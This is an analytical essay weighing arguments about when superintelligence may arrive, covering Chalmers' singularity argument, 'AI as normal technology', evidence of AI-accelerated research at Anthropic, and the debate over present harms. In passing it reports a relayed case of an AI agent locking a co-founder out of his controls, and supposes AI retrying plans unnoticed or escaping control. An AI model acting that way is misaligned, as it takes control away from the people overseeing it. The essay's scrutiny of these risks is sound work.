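3. Soon after that, there will be superintelligence, as far beyond the most intelligent person as that person is beyond a mouse.

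Each premise assumes that nothing gets in the way, such as a war, a ban or a loss of interest. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers thought human-level AI was more likely than not before 2100, but he said he would be surprised to see it within thirty years, and his argument did not claim it would arrive in the 2020s.

He supports the first premise by observing that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, and that people could in principle copy the brain. For the second, he expects that whatever method produces human-level AI can be improved, as most software can. The third premise is Good's reasoning about machines that design better machines.

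In *The Singularity: A Reply*, Chalmers later responded to 26 commentaries. He counted about seven of the commentators as wholehearted sceptics, of whom only three engaged with the premises in detail: the philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, the computer scientist Drew McDermott and the cultural studies scholar Arkady Plotnitsky. The table lists them beside the critics of the concept.

| Critic | What the critic denies |
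|---|---|
| Floridi | None of the premises, if "intelligent" means only successful behaviour. Separately, he finds human-like AI implausible, which counts against the first |
| Mitchell, Chilson and Schwitzgebel | The assumption behind all three, that one scale can rank minds of every kind |
| Chollet | The third. He allowed that civilisation might build AI more intelligent than a person, but denied that such AI could build something better than itself |
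| Blili-Hamelin and colleagues | None. They object to AGI as a goal |
| *What Good is Superintelligent AI?* | None outright. It accepts human-level AI as possible in principle and finds too little support for the later steps |
| Plotnitsky | The first, because the brain and its evolution may be too complex to reproduce |
| Bringsjord | The first, because he thinks human minds can do things that no ordinary computer can |
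| McDermott | The third, because the gains may shrink towards a limit |

Other commentators feared that AI would lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answers that engineers can put the AI in a robot and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate the surroundings along with the brain. Daniel Dennett complains that any measure of intelligence we devise will be centred on humans, and Chalmers replies that it will at least measure something humans care about.

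He answers people who reject the whole idea of intelligence by making the argument without the word. He considers any ability *G* that meets two conditions: we can build systems that have more of it than we do, and having more of it brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to build systems with still more. If each generation multiplies *G* by *δ*, it grows a hundredfold after log(100)/log(*δ*) generations, which is 49 generations if each gains 10%. This growth doesn't depend on what "intelligence" means, though diminishing returns could stop it.

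Chalmers suggested programming as an example of *G*. Forecasters in 2026 use AI research in the same way. Their first milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), so the date they give for it doesn't depend on whether intelligence is one thing or many.

We care about *G* mainly because of some other ability, *H*, such as doing medicine or winning wars, and a rise in *G* matters only if it also raises *H*. Chalmers called the possible failure of this link a correlation obstacle and considered it an open question. He pointed out that the link can be indirect, since a system that is good at design doesn't need tact if it can build another system that has it. But the designers of that second system, human or machine, would need some way to tell whether they had succeeded, and nobody has a reliable test for abilities like tact. The critics' point about separate abilities is strongest here,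 because a forecaster who goes quickly from SAR to AI that beats top experts at nearly everything assumes that the link is strong.

### Ahead in mathematics, behind in common sense

Current systems seem to support the critics. Alex Turner, a former research scientist at Google DeepMind, told a conference held by the Indian broadcaster NDTV that AI abilities are "spiky". He said AI is already superintelligent in many ways in mathematics but still lacks common sense in places. He also said superintelligent AI might be only a year to 18 months away, so he evidently doesn't think this unevenness rules it out.

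Chilson and Schwitzgebel call this pattern "strange intelligence". They argue that a mistake no person would make, such as confusing a strawberry with a toy poodle, doesn't prove that an image classifier lacks broad ability, since people fall for optical illusions that might not fool a machine. They also argue that a high IQ test score is little evidence of an AI's other abilities. Skill at the test's puzzles at best correlates with other abilities in humans, and it may not do so in anything else.

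AI models that score higher on one benchmark tend to score higher on others, so a single capabilities index can rank them fairly well. This is evidence for something like a general factor among AI models of similar design, but it doesn't show where a person would fall on the same index.

The critics are right that there may never be a day when AI is about as intelligent as a person. The philosopher Susan Schneider, whose work Chilson and Schwitzgebel build on, notes that developers would have to make chatbots worse at some things to match the human pattern of abilities. She warns that anyone waiting for a humanlike machine as a sign that superintelligence is near could be caught off guard.

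Chilson and Schwitzgebel go further, and expect people to keep some advantages for as long as our minds and AI work differently. A difference in design is a reason to expect different strengths, but it doesn't show that AI's weakest abilities will stay below the best human level. A pocket calculator, for example, works nothing like a brain, but people can't outperform it at any kind of long division.

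AI may not need to surpass humans at everything to cause serious harm. Turner named persuasion, strategic thinking and cybersecurity as the abilities that matter in an AI that might not follow human intentions. Richards and colleagues, who think extinction by a rogue superintelligence very unlikely, point out that a flawed and not very intelligent system in charge of nuclear weapons could kill millions. They add that the spread of plants in the Late Devonian probably helped cause a mass extinction, and that many of the victims were presumably more intelligent than plants. They offer this as a reason to worry less about superintelligence, but it is equally a reason not to feel safe just because AI is still bad at something.

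An AI's weakness can protect people when its plan needs every step to work. If an AI has a 99% chance of succeeding at each of four steps and a 10% chance at the fifth, the whole plan works less than one time in ten. The protection disappears if the AI can try repeatedly without anyone noticing, pay a person to do the fifth step, or find a plan that doesn't need it. While AI abilities are uneven, people's safety therefore depends more on which abilities lag than on how many do.

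### Forecasts that name their tasks

The conceptual objection has little force against a forecast that AI will complete month-long software projects half the time by 2028. Doubts about whether the test projects resemble real work are about measurement, and better measurement could settle them. The objection also has little force against forecasts of SAR, since a company can find out whether it gets more research from its AI than from its best people. Forecasters who name such milestones already follow the first recommendation of Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, which is to be specific.

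The objection becomes stronger as the list of tasks gets longer. The Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so a single occupation that AI is slow to master could delay the date by years. Top-Expert-Dominating AI has to beat experts at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, so people can disagree about which exceptions are allowed. Superintelligence, as Bostrom defines it, also includes general wisdom and social skills. People don't agree on who the wisest person is or how to test whether an AI is much wiser.

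Two observers in 2035 could therefore know all the same facts about AI and still disagree about whether superintelligence had arrived. A few researchers in the Cybernews survey thought superintelligence had already arrived. More data on AI progress won't remove this uncertainty, and a forecast of a specific year for superintelligence is more precise than the concept allows. But someone who dismisses "superintelligence by 2028" as meaningless still has to estimate how likely AI is to have replaced the best human AI researchers by then.

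## The claim that society will absorb AI slowly

Someone can accept the early dates for AI research and still expect the world of 2030 to look much like today's. The best-known case for this view is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They describe this as the median outcome but give no probabilities.

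In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in September 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that they expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its abilities keep rising fast. They think neither a weak new model nor a breakthrough should change anyone's mind about this thesis. Many readers had taken "normal" to mean that AI would disappoint, and their earlier essay won new admirers when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in August 2025. Narayanan and Kapoor warned these admirers that they might have misunderstood it.

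### Four stages, each with its own pace

Narayanan and Kapoor divide the path from a new AI method to a changed economy into four stages. The examples below come from Narayanan's slides for *AI as Normal Technology*, a talk based on the essay.

| Stage | Example | What limits the pace |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing a method | Large language models | Research |
| Building products | An AI code editor | Making the method useful and reliable in practice |
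| Early adoption | Individuals who make simple apps with AI | How quickly users learn |
| Adaptation | Extreme personalization | Changes to organizations, rules and laws |

A model's test scores belong to the first stage, so they don't show whether a product built on the model is useful. Even a good product can go unused. OpenAI's reasoning models were much better at hard questions, but the guide reports that almost a year after their release, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT users chose one on any given day. OpenAI then made ChatGPT switch to them automatically, and use rose sharply. In that case the product itself caused the delay, and OpenAI could fix it quickly.

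Institutions are harder to fix. Air traffic control still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology, although everyone involved can see the drawbacks. Narayanan and Kapoor also find that AI tends to speed up the parts of a job that weren't causing the delay. If a permit takes two months to prepare and eight months to approve, an AI that prepares it in an afternoon saves only a fifth of the total time. In law, faster drafting may not save either side anything, because both sides draft faster.

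### Capability and power

In the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor also consider superintelligence incoherent as people usually conceive it. They propose splitting "intelligence" into capability and power (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). Capability is what a system can do, while power is how far it can change the world around it. A brilliant chemist has the capability to design a drug but can't sell it until patients have taken part in trials and a regulator has approved the results, and an AI with the same knowledge would have to wait as well.

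This is why they expect the change to take decades even if AI learns to improve itself. Many of the limits on an AI's power lie outside the AI, so it can't remove them by improving its own design. They add that biology doesn't fix people's abilities, because people keep acquiring better tools, including AI. For example, they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained teams of people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections.

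Scott Alexander, a co-author of *AI 2027*, replied that there is no reason to think evolution made humans the best possible forecasters. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that they meant trained teams with simple software, not unaided brains. They think such a team already comes close to the best forecast that the available data allow, whereas in chess a computer gains a great deal from sheer calculation. Forecasting tournaments can settle this dispute.

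It is right to distinguish capability from power, but the two are not separate enough to support the argument. People gain power by earning money, winning allies, finding loopholes and sometimes stealing, all of which take capability. A regulator can make an AI company wait for a drug trial, but it is less clear what would make a very capable system wait if it, or the person using it, were willing to break the law.

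### Forty years to electrify a factory

Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to take decades to absorb AI, and they base this on history. The standard example is the electrification of factories, which the economist Paul David used in 1990 to explain why computers had not yet made the economy noticeably more productive. According to *The dynamo, the computer, and ChatGPT*, inventors had a working light bulb in 1879, but in 1900 only 3% of American homes had electric lighting, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in factories.

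The first factories to electrify mostly swapped one large steam engine for one large electric motor. The motor drove every machine in the building through the same overhead shafts and belts, so the owner gained little. *The Dynamo & the Computer*, a summary of David's article, places this "group drive" around 1900 and its replacement, "unit drive", in the 1920s. With unit drive, each machine had its own motor, so factories no longer needed heavy roofs to carry the shafts or several storeys to keep them short. Managers could arrange machines in the order of the work and repair one section without stopping the rest.

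The large gains therefore came more than forty years after the bulb, and the longest part of the delay was waiting for people to redesign the factory. According to David, electric motors still supplied only slightly more than half of factory power in the early 1920s.

AI will probably not take as long as electricity did. Factory owners had to put up new buildings and wait for power stations, whereas most offices already have the computers and connections that AI needs. An article in the IMF's magazine (2025) points out that computing raised productivity faster than steam had in its early decades, and concludes that society has become better at using new technology. Some forecasters expect a much bigger break with the past. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) sets out their case that a sufficiently general AI could learn on the job, adapt to each organization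 and solve its own deployment problems. Such an AI might plan how to redesign a factory, but people would still have to approve the plan, pay for it and retrain the staff.

### Adoption in 2025 and 2026

The US Census Bureau regularly asks a large sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI. About 18% said yes in November 2025 and 22% in July 2026. New technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, on which the odds of adoption, *p* / (1 − *p*), grow at a constant rate, where *p* is the share of firms using the technology. The odds for AI rose 28% in those eight months, from 0.220 to 0.282. If they kept growing at that rate, half of US firms would use AI by late 2029 and nine-tenths by about 2035, though rounding in the two percentages could shift the first date by a year.

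By the same arithmetic, AI is spreading much faster than electricity did in factories, though the comparison is rough. Electric motors took about twenty years to go from supplying just under 5% of factory power to just over half, a roughly twentyfold increase in the odds. At the recent rate, the odds for AI would grow twentyfold in eight years. The comparison overstates the difference, because the Census Bureau counts a firm as a user however little it uses AI, while the factory figures measure the share of power that electric motors supplied.

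Surveys of workers give higher numbers. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) cites a survey in which 40% of US employees used AI at work, up from 20% in 2023. The two surveys can both be right, since most firms are small while large firms employ many people, and some employees use a chatbot without their employer's knowledge. Anthropic, which sells AI, calls this speed of adoption unprecedented. Narayanan and Kapoor object that "deployment is not diffusion" and want to know how long people use AI and what for. They cite a survey of American doctors in which a majority used AI, but this included transcribing dictated notes. The share who asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis was 11% in 2023 and 12% in 2024. Those figures are two years old, and the models have improved greatly since.

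The objection matters because the economic effect depends on several fractions multiplied together. Suppose 22% of the workforce is in firms that use AI, those firms use it for a tenth of their work, and it saves a quarter of the time on that tenth. The total saving is

0.22 × 0.10 × 0.25 = 0.0055,

or about half of one percent of all working time. Only the first of these numbers resembles anything the Census Bureau measured. But the example shows how AI could be in use at a fifth of firms and still be almost invisible in national statistics. It also shows how the effect could grow quickly, because doubling all three fractions would multiply it by eight.

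Software is the best place to look for early effects, because programmers took up AI first. In a September 2026 comment, Narayanan wrote that many companies now have AI write nearly all their code but still need engineers. He said they ship software moderately faster, but that the benefit to users is unclear and worries about code quality and burnout are growing. He gives no figures, and the pattern he describes is one his own essay would predict. But his account is plausible, because writing code was only one step among many, and people still have to decide what to build, test it and find someone who wants it.

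None of these results can distinguish a slow technology from one that is about to take off. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* notes that history would lead us to expect a lag in measured productivity even from a transformative technology. The figures for electricity were just as disappointing in 1900.

### Research inside the companies

The main reply to Narayanan and Kapoor is that AI research can speed up even if most of the world doesn't adopt AI. A company such as Anthropic can train a model, give it to its own researchers and reorganize their work around it within weeks. All four of Narayanan and Kapoor's stages then take place inside one firm, whose staff understand the technology unusually well and don't need a customer's approval. Nothing comparable happened with electricity, because dynamos couldn't help engineers design better ones.

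This seems to be happening to some degree, judging by METR's finding that Anthropic's rate of progress had roughly doubled. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* stresses that three of the models behind that finding are better than any the public has seen. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve their successors.) AI capabilities could therefore get far ahead of society's use of them. By the time hospitals have worked out how to use the models of 2025, AI companies may have systems that can replace their own researchers.

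In response, Narayanan and Kapoor repeat that the bottlenecks are external, so self-improvement would not lead to superintelligence. They also argue that AI can't become fully general in a laboratory because it needs feedback from the real world, which takes time to collect. If so, slow diffusion would delay the development of capable AI as well as its effects.

The need for real-world feedback is important, but it doesn't apply equally to every milestone. Makers of driverless cars needed years of driving on public roads because rare accidents happen only there. An AI that is learning to do AI research needs computers, experiments and colleagues who can judge the results, and an AI company has all of these on site. The need for feedback is therefore a weak reason to expect a long wait for a Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR). It is a better reason to doubt that AI would go on within months to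 beat the best doctors, negotiators and managers, whose mistakes may take years to be discovered. Even in those fields, companies can buy records or hire experts, so it's unclear how much real-world practice an AI needs.

In a September comment responding to Anthropic's chart of how much research its AI does at each level of independence, Narayanan argued that automating tasks, speeding up progress and starting an intelligence explosion are separate steps, and that none guarantees the next. He cited software engineering as a precedent. He expects AI to take over any task that people can specify, leaving them the hard-to-define work between tasks. He also warned that researchers who all use similar models may converge on similar ideas, and that the field as a whole could then learn less even as each researcher produces more.

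Narayanan wrote this more than a month before METR published its findings, which weaken one of the distinctions he drew. At Anthropic, automating tasks seems to have been followed by faster progress, at least on the abilities that benchmarks measure. His point about the work between tasks has held up better, since METR found that people still run the research. A large part of that work is choosing which experiments are worth doing, and the AI Futures forecasters expect AI to become good at this in 2027.

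He thinks the human bottleneck is worth keeping because it gives people regular chances to notice that something is wrong. He thinks people could lose control in a fully closed loop, where AI builds its successor with no human involved, and he would rather see governments regulate that than limit computing power. Although he rejects the forecasts of an intelligence explosion, this position commits him to watching the same few laboratories that worry the forecasters.

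### Where the two camps agree

In November 2025 Asterisk published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. It grew out of a workshop that July, where participants looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and found none.

The statement defines "strong AGI" as AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as top humans, and do virtually everything people do faster and more cheaply. Both sides agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists, and that strong AGI built and deployed within ten years would not be normal at all. Narayanan and Kapoor accepted that their framework would have failed in that case. They expect people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least fifty years.

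Both sides also thought that AI might match or beat experts on most existing benchmarks, including the ARC-AGI-3 games, by 2027 or 2028 and might still fail to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. High scores on those games therefore do not contradict Narayanan and Kapoor, who had said that such tests reveal little about real jobs. The five authors called for outside audits and protection for whistleblowers, and they agreed that a secret intelligence explosion would be dangerous.

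One of these points of agreement no longer holds. All five had said that strong AGI would probably not arrive before 2029, and the three who wrote *AI 2027* gave medians of 2030, 2033 and 2035. A year later, Lifland and colleagues expected SAR in 2027 and saw a substantial chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks before 2028.

Narayanan and Kapoor concede in a footnote to their guide that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that it is more likely to be wrong if someone achieves recursive self-improvement. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine-learning conference in Seoul in July that the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity of that kind. He added that nothing a company achieves in its lab will suddenly put everyone out of work.

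### A capable system and a changed economy

That last claim can be true even if the early forecasts are right. If a company has a SAR at the end of 2027 and the economy takes another twenty to forty years to reorganize around what follows, the transformation would arrive between 2047 and 2067. A person who says that AI will transform society in "twenty to fifty years" might be making this forecast, in which case they would not disagree with Lifland about 2027.

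The delay would give workers, schools and governments time to adjust. It would be shorter if AI were good at managing its own adoption, which nobody has yet tested with a system as capable as the one in the forecast. But slow adoption can't show that the SAR itself will be late, because its builders are also its first users. It also wouldn't delay every effect, since someone could use AI to attack a hospital's computers before the hospital had adopted AI.

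## The claim that present harms should come first

Some critics of superintelligence forecasts object less to the dates than to the attention the subject gets. One of the best-known objections, from March 2023, was a reply to an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on extreme risks from technology. The letter asked AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It cited a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, known informally as "Stochastic Parrots". Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, who wrote that paper, disagreed strongly with the letter. DAIR (2023), the research institute that Gebru founded, published their reply three days after the letter appeared.

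They complained that the letter addressed none of the harms AI was already causing. They said companies were exploiting workers and taking people's data to build products, synthetic media was spreading widely, and a few people were gaining too much power. They wanted the people most affected to have a say, such as immigrants watched by automated border systems, workers traumatised by filtering the output of chatbots, and artists whose work companies had taken. They also asked for laws requiring companies to disclose their training data and model designs and take responsibility for what their products do.

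None of these demands depends on when superintelligence might arrive. The wider argument combines three claims: that present harms are certain while superintelligence is speculative, that attention to superintelligence takes resources from work on present harms, and that talk of superintelligence benefits the companies that build AI. Each claim needs its own evidence, and only the first is about timing.

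### Documented harms and predicted ones

Present harms already have victims, and some have been measured or recorded in court. In *AI and the falling sky* (2024), Jecker, Atuire and colleagues cite a preliminary study in which GPT-4 gave different diagnoses and treatment advice depending on a patient's race or gender. They also describe a US court that fined a lawyer $5,000 for a brief citing precedents that ChatGPT had invented. AI can also harm people by leaving them out: in Mozambique, where about 90% of people have no internet access, the average household generates no digital data, so systems trained on such data may serve people there badly.

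Superintelligence has no comparable record. Jecker and colleagues quote Eliezer Yudkowsky on this point, who wrote that nobody can consult actuarial statistics for AI the way they can for asteroid strikes.

El Louadi (2025) goes further in *Humanity in the Age of AI*, dated 30 November. He separates observable risks, such as bias and the concentration of computing power, from speculative ones. He says that catastrophe requires sustained self-improvement, autonomous strategic awareness and misalignment that nobody can fix, and that nobody had observed any of these in the sixty years since Good's essay. He adds that people had conceived every major advance of 2023–2025, and that no leading model had invented a new kind of architecture by itself.

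He offers two graphs as evidence that AI has not begun to speed up its own development, but neither is a good test. The first shows smooth progress. He calculated it from the growth of training computation and a formula that converts computation into prediction error, so it would look the same whether or not AI had started to improve the research. The second shows that yearly gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025 while spending rose about fivefold. But leading models were already scoring around 90% by 2024, which left little room for large gains.

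El Louadi's statement about self-improvement also soon looked outdated, since METR's best guess a year later was that AI had caused most of the acceleration at Anthropic. This is evidence of the feedback he thought was absent, although it isn't the autonomous process that Good described.

Evidence on the other two conditions is thinner. METR agreed that Anthropic's models of mid-July 2026 posed little risk of catastrophe, which supports him. A case relayed by Zvi Mowshowitz counts against him: an AI agent locked a company's co-founder out of his main controls. This may have been a badly designed response to a fault rather than a strategy, but the agent still took control away from a person without being asked.

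El Louadi also argues that sixty years without an intelligence explosion should make people more sceptical. The size of that effect depends on what believers expected. If an explosion can start only when AI is good enough to do AI research, then its absence in 1985 or 2005 was almost certain whether or not Good was right. Suppose someone thought an explosion was as likely as not to be possible, and that even if it was possible, there was a 95% chance of seeing none by 2025. Her probability after seeing none would be

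0.5 × 0.95 / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.49.

Sixty uneventful years would have lowered it by about one percentage point.

The line between observable and speculative harms is also less clear than his table suggests. He lists more than 300 million jobs "at risk" among the observable harms, but that figure is a prediction of how many jobs AI could affect. People usually want governments to act on such predictions before the jobs disappear.

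A harm that is certain doesn't automatically deserve attention before one that is uncertain. The philosopher Huw Price, a former academic director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, makes this point in *Big bang, low bar*, replying to *Nature*'s 2023 editorial against talk of AI doomsday. He argues that in ordinary risk management, a small chance of an enormous loss can be enough to justify precautions. Engineers, for example, design dams for floods that most dams will never face. The lack of a reliable probability for superintelligence is a good reason to distrust precise figures, but it doesn't make the probability zero.

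### Whether concern for one risk displaces another

Critics often say that existential risk "distracts" from present harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 members of the public. They recruited 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part in more than one experiment.

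Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. Others read about AI's immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of *The New York Times* so that the texts would differ in subject but not in writing quality. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how large their impact would be.

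The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If the headlines also distracted people from immediate harms, ratings of those harms should have fallen compared with the control group. The table gives the change in those ratings.

| Rating of immediate harms | Scale | First measured | Repeated in June 2024 |
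|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing them | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (February) | +0.12 |
| Likelihood within ten years | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (May) | +0.07 |
| Impact if they occur | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (May) | +0.11 |

Only the fall of 0.42 in perceived impact suggests distraction. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant by chance even if the headlines had no effect. After correction for the number of tests, the fall narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance, and it didn't appear again in June. The June figures imply a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 for the effect, which excludes a fall as large as the one in May but not a small one.

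Participants in every group also thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones. The researchers do not seem to have been hoping for a result that would help people who worry about extinction. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that Hoes called their concern "sci-fi doom" when she announced the findings.

A smaller literature supports the same conclusion. Häggström cites a 2023 experiment by Daniel Friedrich in which people who first read about AI safety showed more support for dealing with the problems that AI ethicists study.

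These experiments measured opinions shortly after people had read a few paragraphs, so they can't show the effects of years of coverage or how a minister would spend a fixed research budget. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (September 2026) concludes that the Zurich results count against a simple distraction effect in individuals but leave open the effects on funding, regulation and whose expertise institutions use. It discusses them alongside work by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential agendas for governing AI can make documented harms less visible.

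### Budgets and laws

Häggström points out that attention to AI safety could either hurt or help AI ethics. If the two fields divide a fixed pool of money, more for safety leaves less for ethics. But alarm about AI may enlarge the pool. Suppose ethics gets 60% of it, and publicity about extinction cuts that share to 40%. Ethics still gets more money than before if the pool grows by more than half, since 40% of 150 equals 60% of 100.

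The main evidence on what happened comes from Grunewald (2023), in *Attention on Existential Risk from AI Likely Hasn't Distracted from Current Harms from AI*. As Häggström reports, Grunewald examined several signs of attention and funding after the open letters of spring 2023 and found that AI ethics had gained substantially by the end of the year. But ChatGPT had made the whole subject popular, so AI ethics might have gained more without the talk of extinction. The data end in 2023, before much of the growth in government spending on AI safety.

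AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group based in Berlin, argues that AI safety has received too much money. Its position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, by Müller and Spielkamp, reports that Open Philanthropy directed $336 million to AI safety research, a figure taken from a 2023 forum post. The figure shows that safety research had a rich supporter, but not that the money would otherwise have gone to work on present harms. Open Philanthropy chose AI safety partly because of the risk of extinction. Without that concern, it might have spent more on preventing pandemics or on global health.

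The causes that lose resources may therefore be outside AI. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan, who asked why anyone would buy anti-malarial nets "when there's a robot apocalypse to halt". They add that William MacAskill, a leading advocate of longtermism (the view that improving the far future is a key moral priority), accepts that it can direct resources away from the global poor. This argument about diversion is more plausible than the usual one, because donors who follow longtermist reasoning do compare spending on AI with spending on malaria.

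Public money is different, since a ministry that pays for research on controlling future systems could have spent the same sum on checking welfare software for bias. Müller and Spielkamp mention the British government's Alignment Project, an international fund for research on keeping AI systems under control. To show that the project diverted money from present harms, someone would have to compare what the government departments involved spent on both kinds of work before and after 2023.

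*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) offers some counterexamples from lawmaking in which concern about future AI did not stop politicians from dealing with present harms. In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and other present problems, and vetoed a bill about catastrophic risks from the largest models. President Biden's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud, disinformation and lost jobs.

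The examples are few, and Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works for the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. Müller and Spielkamp describe a less public route to influence. An Open Philanthropy fellowship placed a staff member with Senator Martin Heinrich in 2022, and Heinrich later became one of four senators leading the US Senate's work on AI policy. This shows access to the people who set the agenda, but it doesn't identify any bill on present harms that failed as a result.

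Swoboda and colleagues concede that some trade-offs are real. A company worried about bias might focus on removing toxic material from training data, which might not help prevent a more capable model from escaping control. The two kinds of work also compete for specialists. On the available evidence, people don't stop caring about present harms when they hear warnings about extinction, but the effect on budgets is largely unmeasured.

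### Ideology and sales talk

Talk of superintelligence can help companies even if it doesn't divert any money. In its reply, DAIR argues that phrases such as "powerful digital minds" exaggerate what AI can do and make a product seem responsible for its own behaviour. It adds that "Accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders." If a bank's software wrongly refuses a loan, the customer needs to know who chose the software and who can correct it, and discussing the software's supposed goals won't help her find out.

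In a related objection, Margaret Mitchell said the letter set priorities that benefited supporters of the Future of Life Institute, to which Elon Musk's foundation is a major donor. Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* quotes her as adding, "Ignoring active harms right now is a privilege that some of us don't have."

Companies might benefit from warning that their product could end the world, because the warning also advertises the product's power. Governments may decide that only the companies understand such a product, and let them write the rules. Müller and Spielkamp add that extinction is a convenient risk for a company to discuss because it doesn't threaten this year's profits. Profits continue if the AI stays under control, and no longer matter if it doesn't. By contrast, a law on data theft or working conditions would cost money immediately.

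Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goal of building AGI to a group of movements they call TESCREAL: transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. In DAIR's *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a summary of their 2024 paper, they argue that the values behind much of the effort to build AGI are rooted in Anglo-American eugenics. They say these movements use the language of safety and benefit to humanity to avoid accountability. They would rather researchers built systems for well-defined tasks, which engineers can test properly.

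This history may explain why some people find superintelligence attractive, and which people they leave out when they imagine the future. It doesn't show whether or when AI will surpass people, and a transhumanist's forecast can be right. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) also warns that critics of AGI, including Gebru and Torres, risk treating these movements as more uniform than they are. Some people in them run AI companies, while others want governments to shut the research down.

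Torres replies, according to Häggström, that people who want a pause today will join the race to superintelligence once they think someone has made it safe, so they don't truly oppose it. Häggström grants that the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all signed a statement on the risk of extinction while continuing to race. But he accuses Gebru and Torres of "grievance archaeology" and of quoting Hinton unfairly. They quoted Hinton's claim that machines taking over from people was a more serious threat than discrimination, but left out the end of his sentence, where he said that discrimination was happening now and needed urgent action.

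The commercial argument has a similar weakness. Swoboda and colleagues observe that tobacco and energy companies played down the dangers of their products, and that frightening lawmakers is a risky way to avoid regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers accused OpenAI of using restrictive agreements to keep staff from warning regulators about safety. A company that wanted people to worry would have little reason to do that. ChatGPT's popularity is also a simpler explanation for the investment boom than fear of extinction. Funding for generative AI rose almost eightfold in 2023, to $25.2 billion, after ChatGPT had shown investors that such a product could be popular.

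Executives have used the opposite argument too. Nick Clegg, then head of global affairs at Meta, dismissed speculation about future AI and said that present problems deserved full attention. Meta also had a commercial interest in how people saw AI. If motives discredit a warning from OpenAI, they also discredit reassurance from Meta, so we need evidence from people who profit from neither. METR tried to provide some at Anthropic, but Anthropic cut much of it from the published report. Gebru and her co-authors are right that the companies have too much control over what the public can know, and the public can't properly check how close superintelligence is.

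### Whether a distant date justifies waiting

Häggström wants to drop the labels "near-term" and "long-term", which build a forecast into the names of the problems. Someone who agrees to call loss of control a long-term risk has already partly accepted that it can wait. The label "near-term" can also mislead, because if a state builds its welfare system around biased software, the damage may last for decades.

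Even a date that really is distant doesn't settle when to start preparing. That depends on how the chance of early arrival compares with the time preparation takes. Suppose the preparation takes *L* years and people wait *w* years before they begin. With the constant yearly chance used earlier to read medians, and a median *T* years away, the chance that AI arrives before they are ready is

1 − 0.5^((*w*+*L*)/*T*).

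The table assumes that preparation takes ten years.

| Median date | Chance of being unready if work starts now | Chance if work starts in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 24 years away | 25% | 44% |
| 50 years away | 13% | 24% |
| 100 years away | 7% | 13% |

If the yearly chance of superintelligence is constant, a ten-year delay adds about eleven percentage points to the risk of being caught unprepared for someone who expects it in fifty years. If the yearly chance instead starts at zero and climbs steadily, the same delay raises the risk from about 3% to about 10%. With a median 24 years away, the climbing chance means the delay raises the risk from 11% to 38%, a bigger jump than under a constant rate. Believing that superintelligence won't arrive in the next few years is therefore not always a reason to delay preparation.

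Ten years is a guess, but large preparations do take years. The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021, and the act entered into force in August 2024, with most of its requirements set to apply later. Technical work can take longer. Häggström wrote in 2024 that nobody had presented a convincing plan for giving a superintelligent AI the right goals, although a few people had been working on the problem since the early 2000s. If the AI Futures Project's dates are right, governments and companies don't have ten years to prepare, so anyone who accepts those dates has to ask what could be done in one year.

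A plan to watch the forecasts and start preparing when the date is within ten years works only if the forecasts give enough warning. AI Impacts' median date for high-level machine intelligence moved thirteen years earlier in fourteen months, and Eli Lifland's median for a Superhuman AI Researcher recently moved from about 2030 to 2027. Someone who had planned to start preparing three years before Lifland's date would have lost all three years when he revised it.

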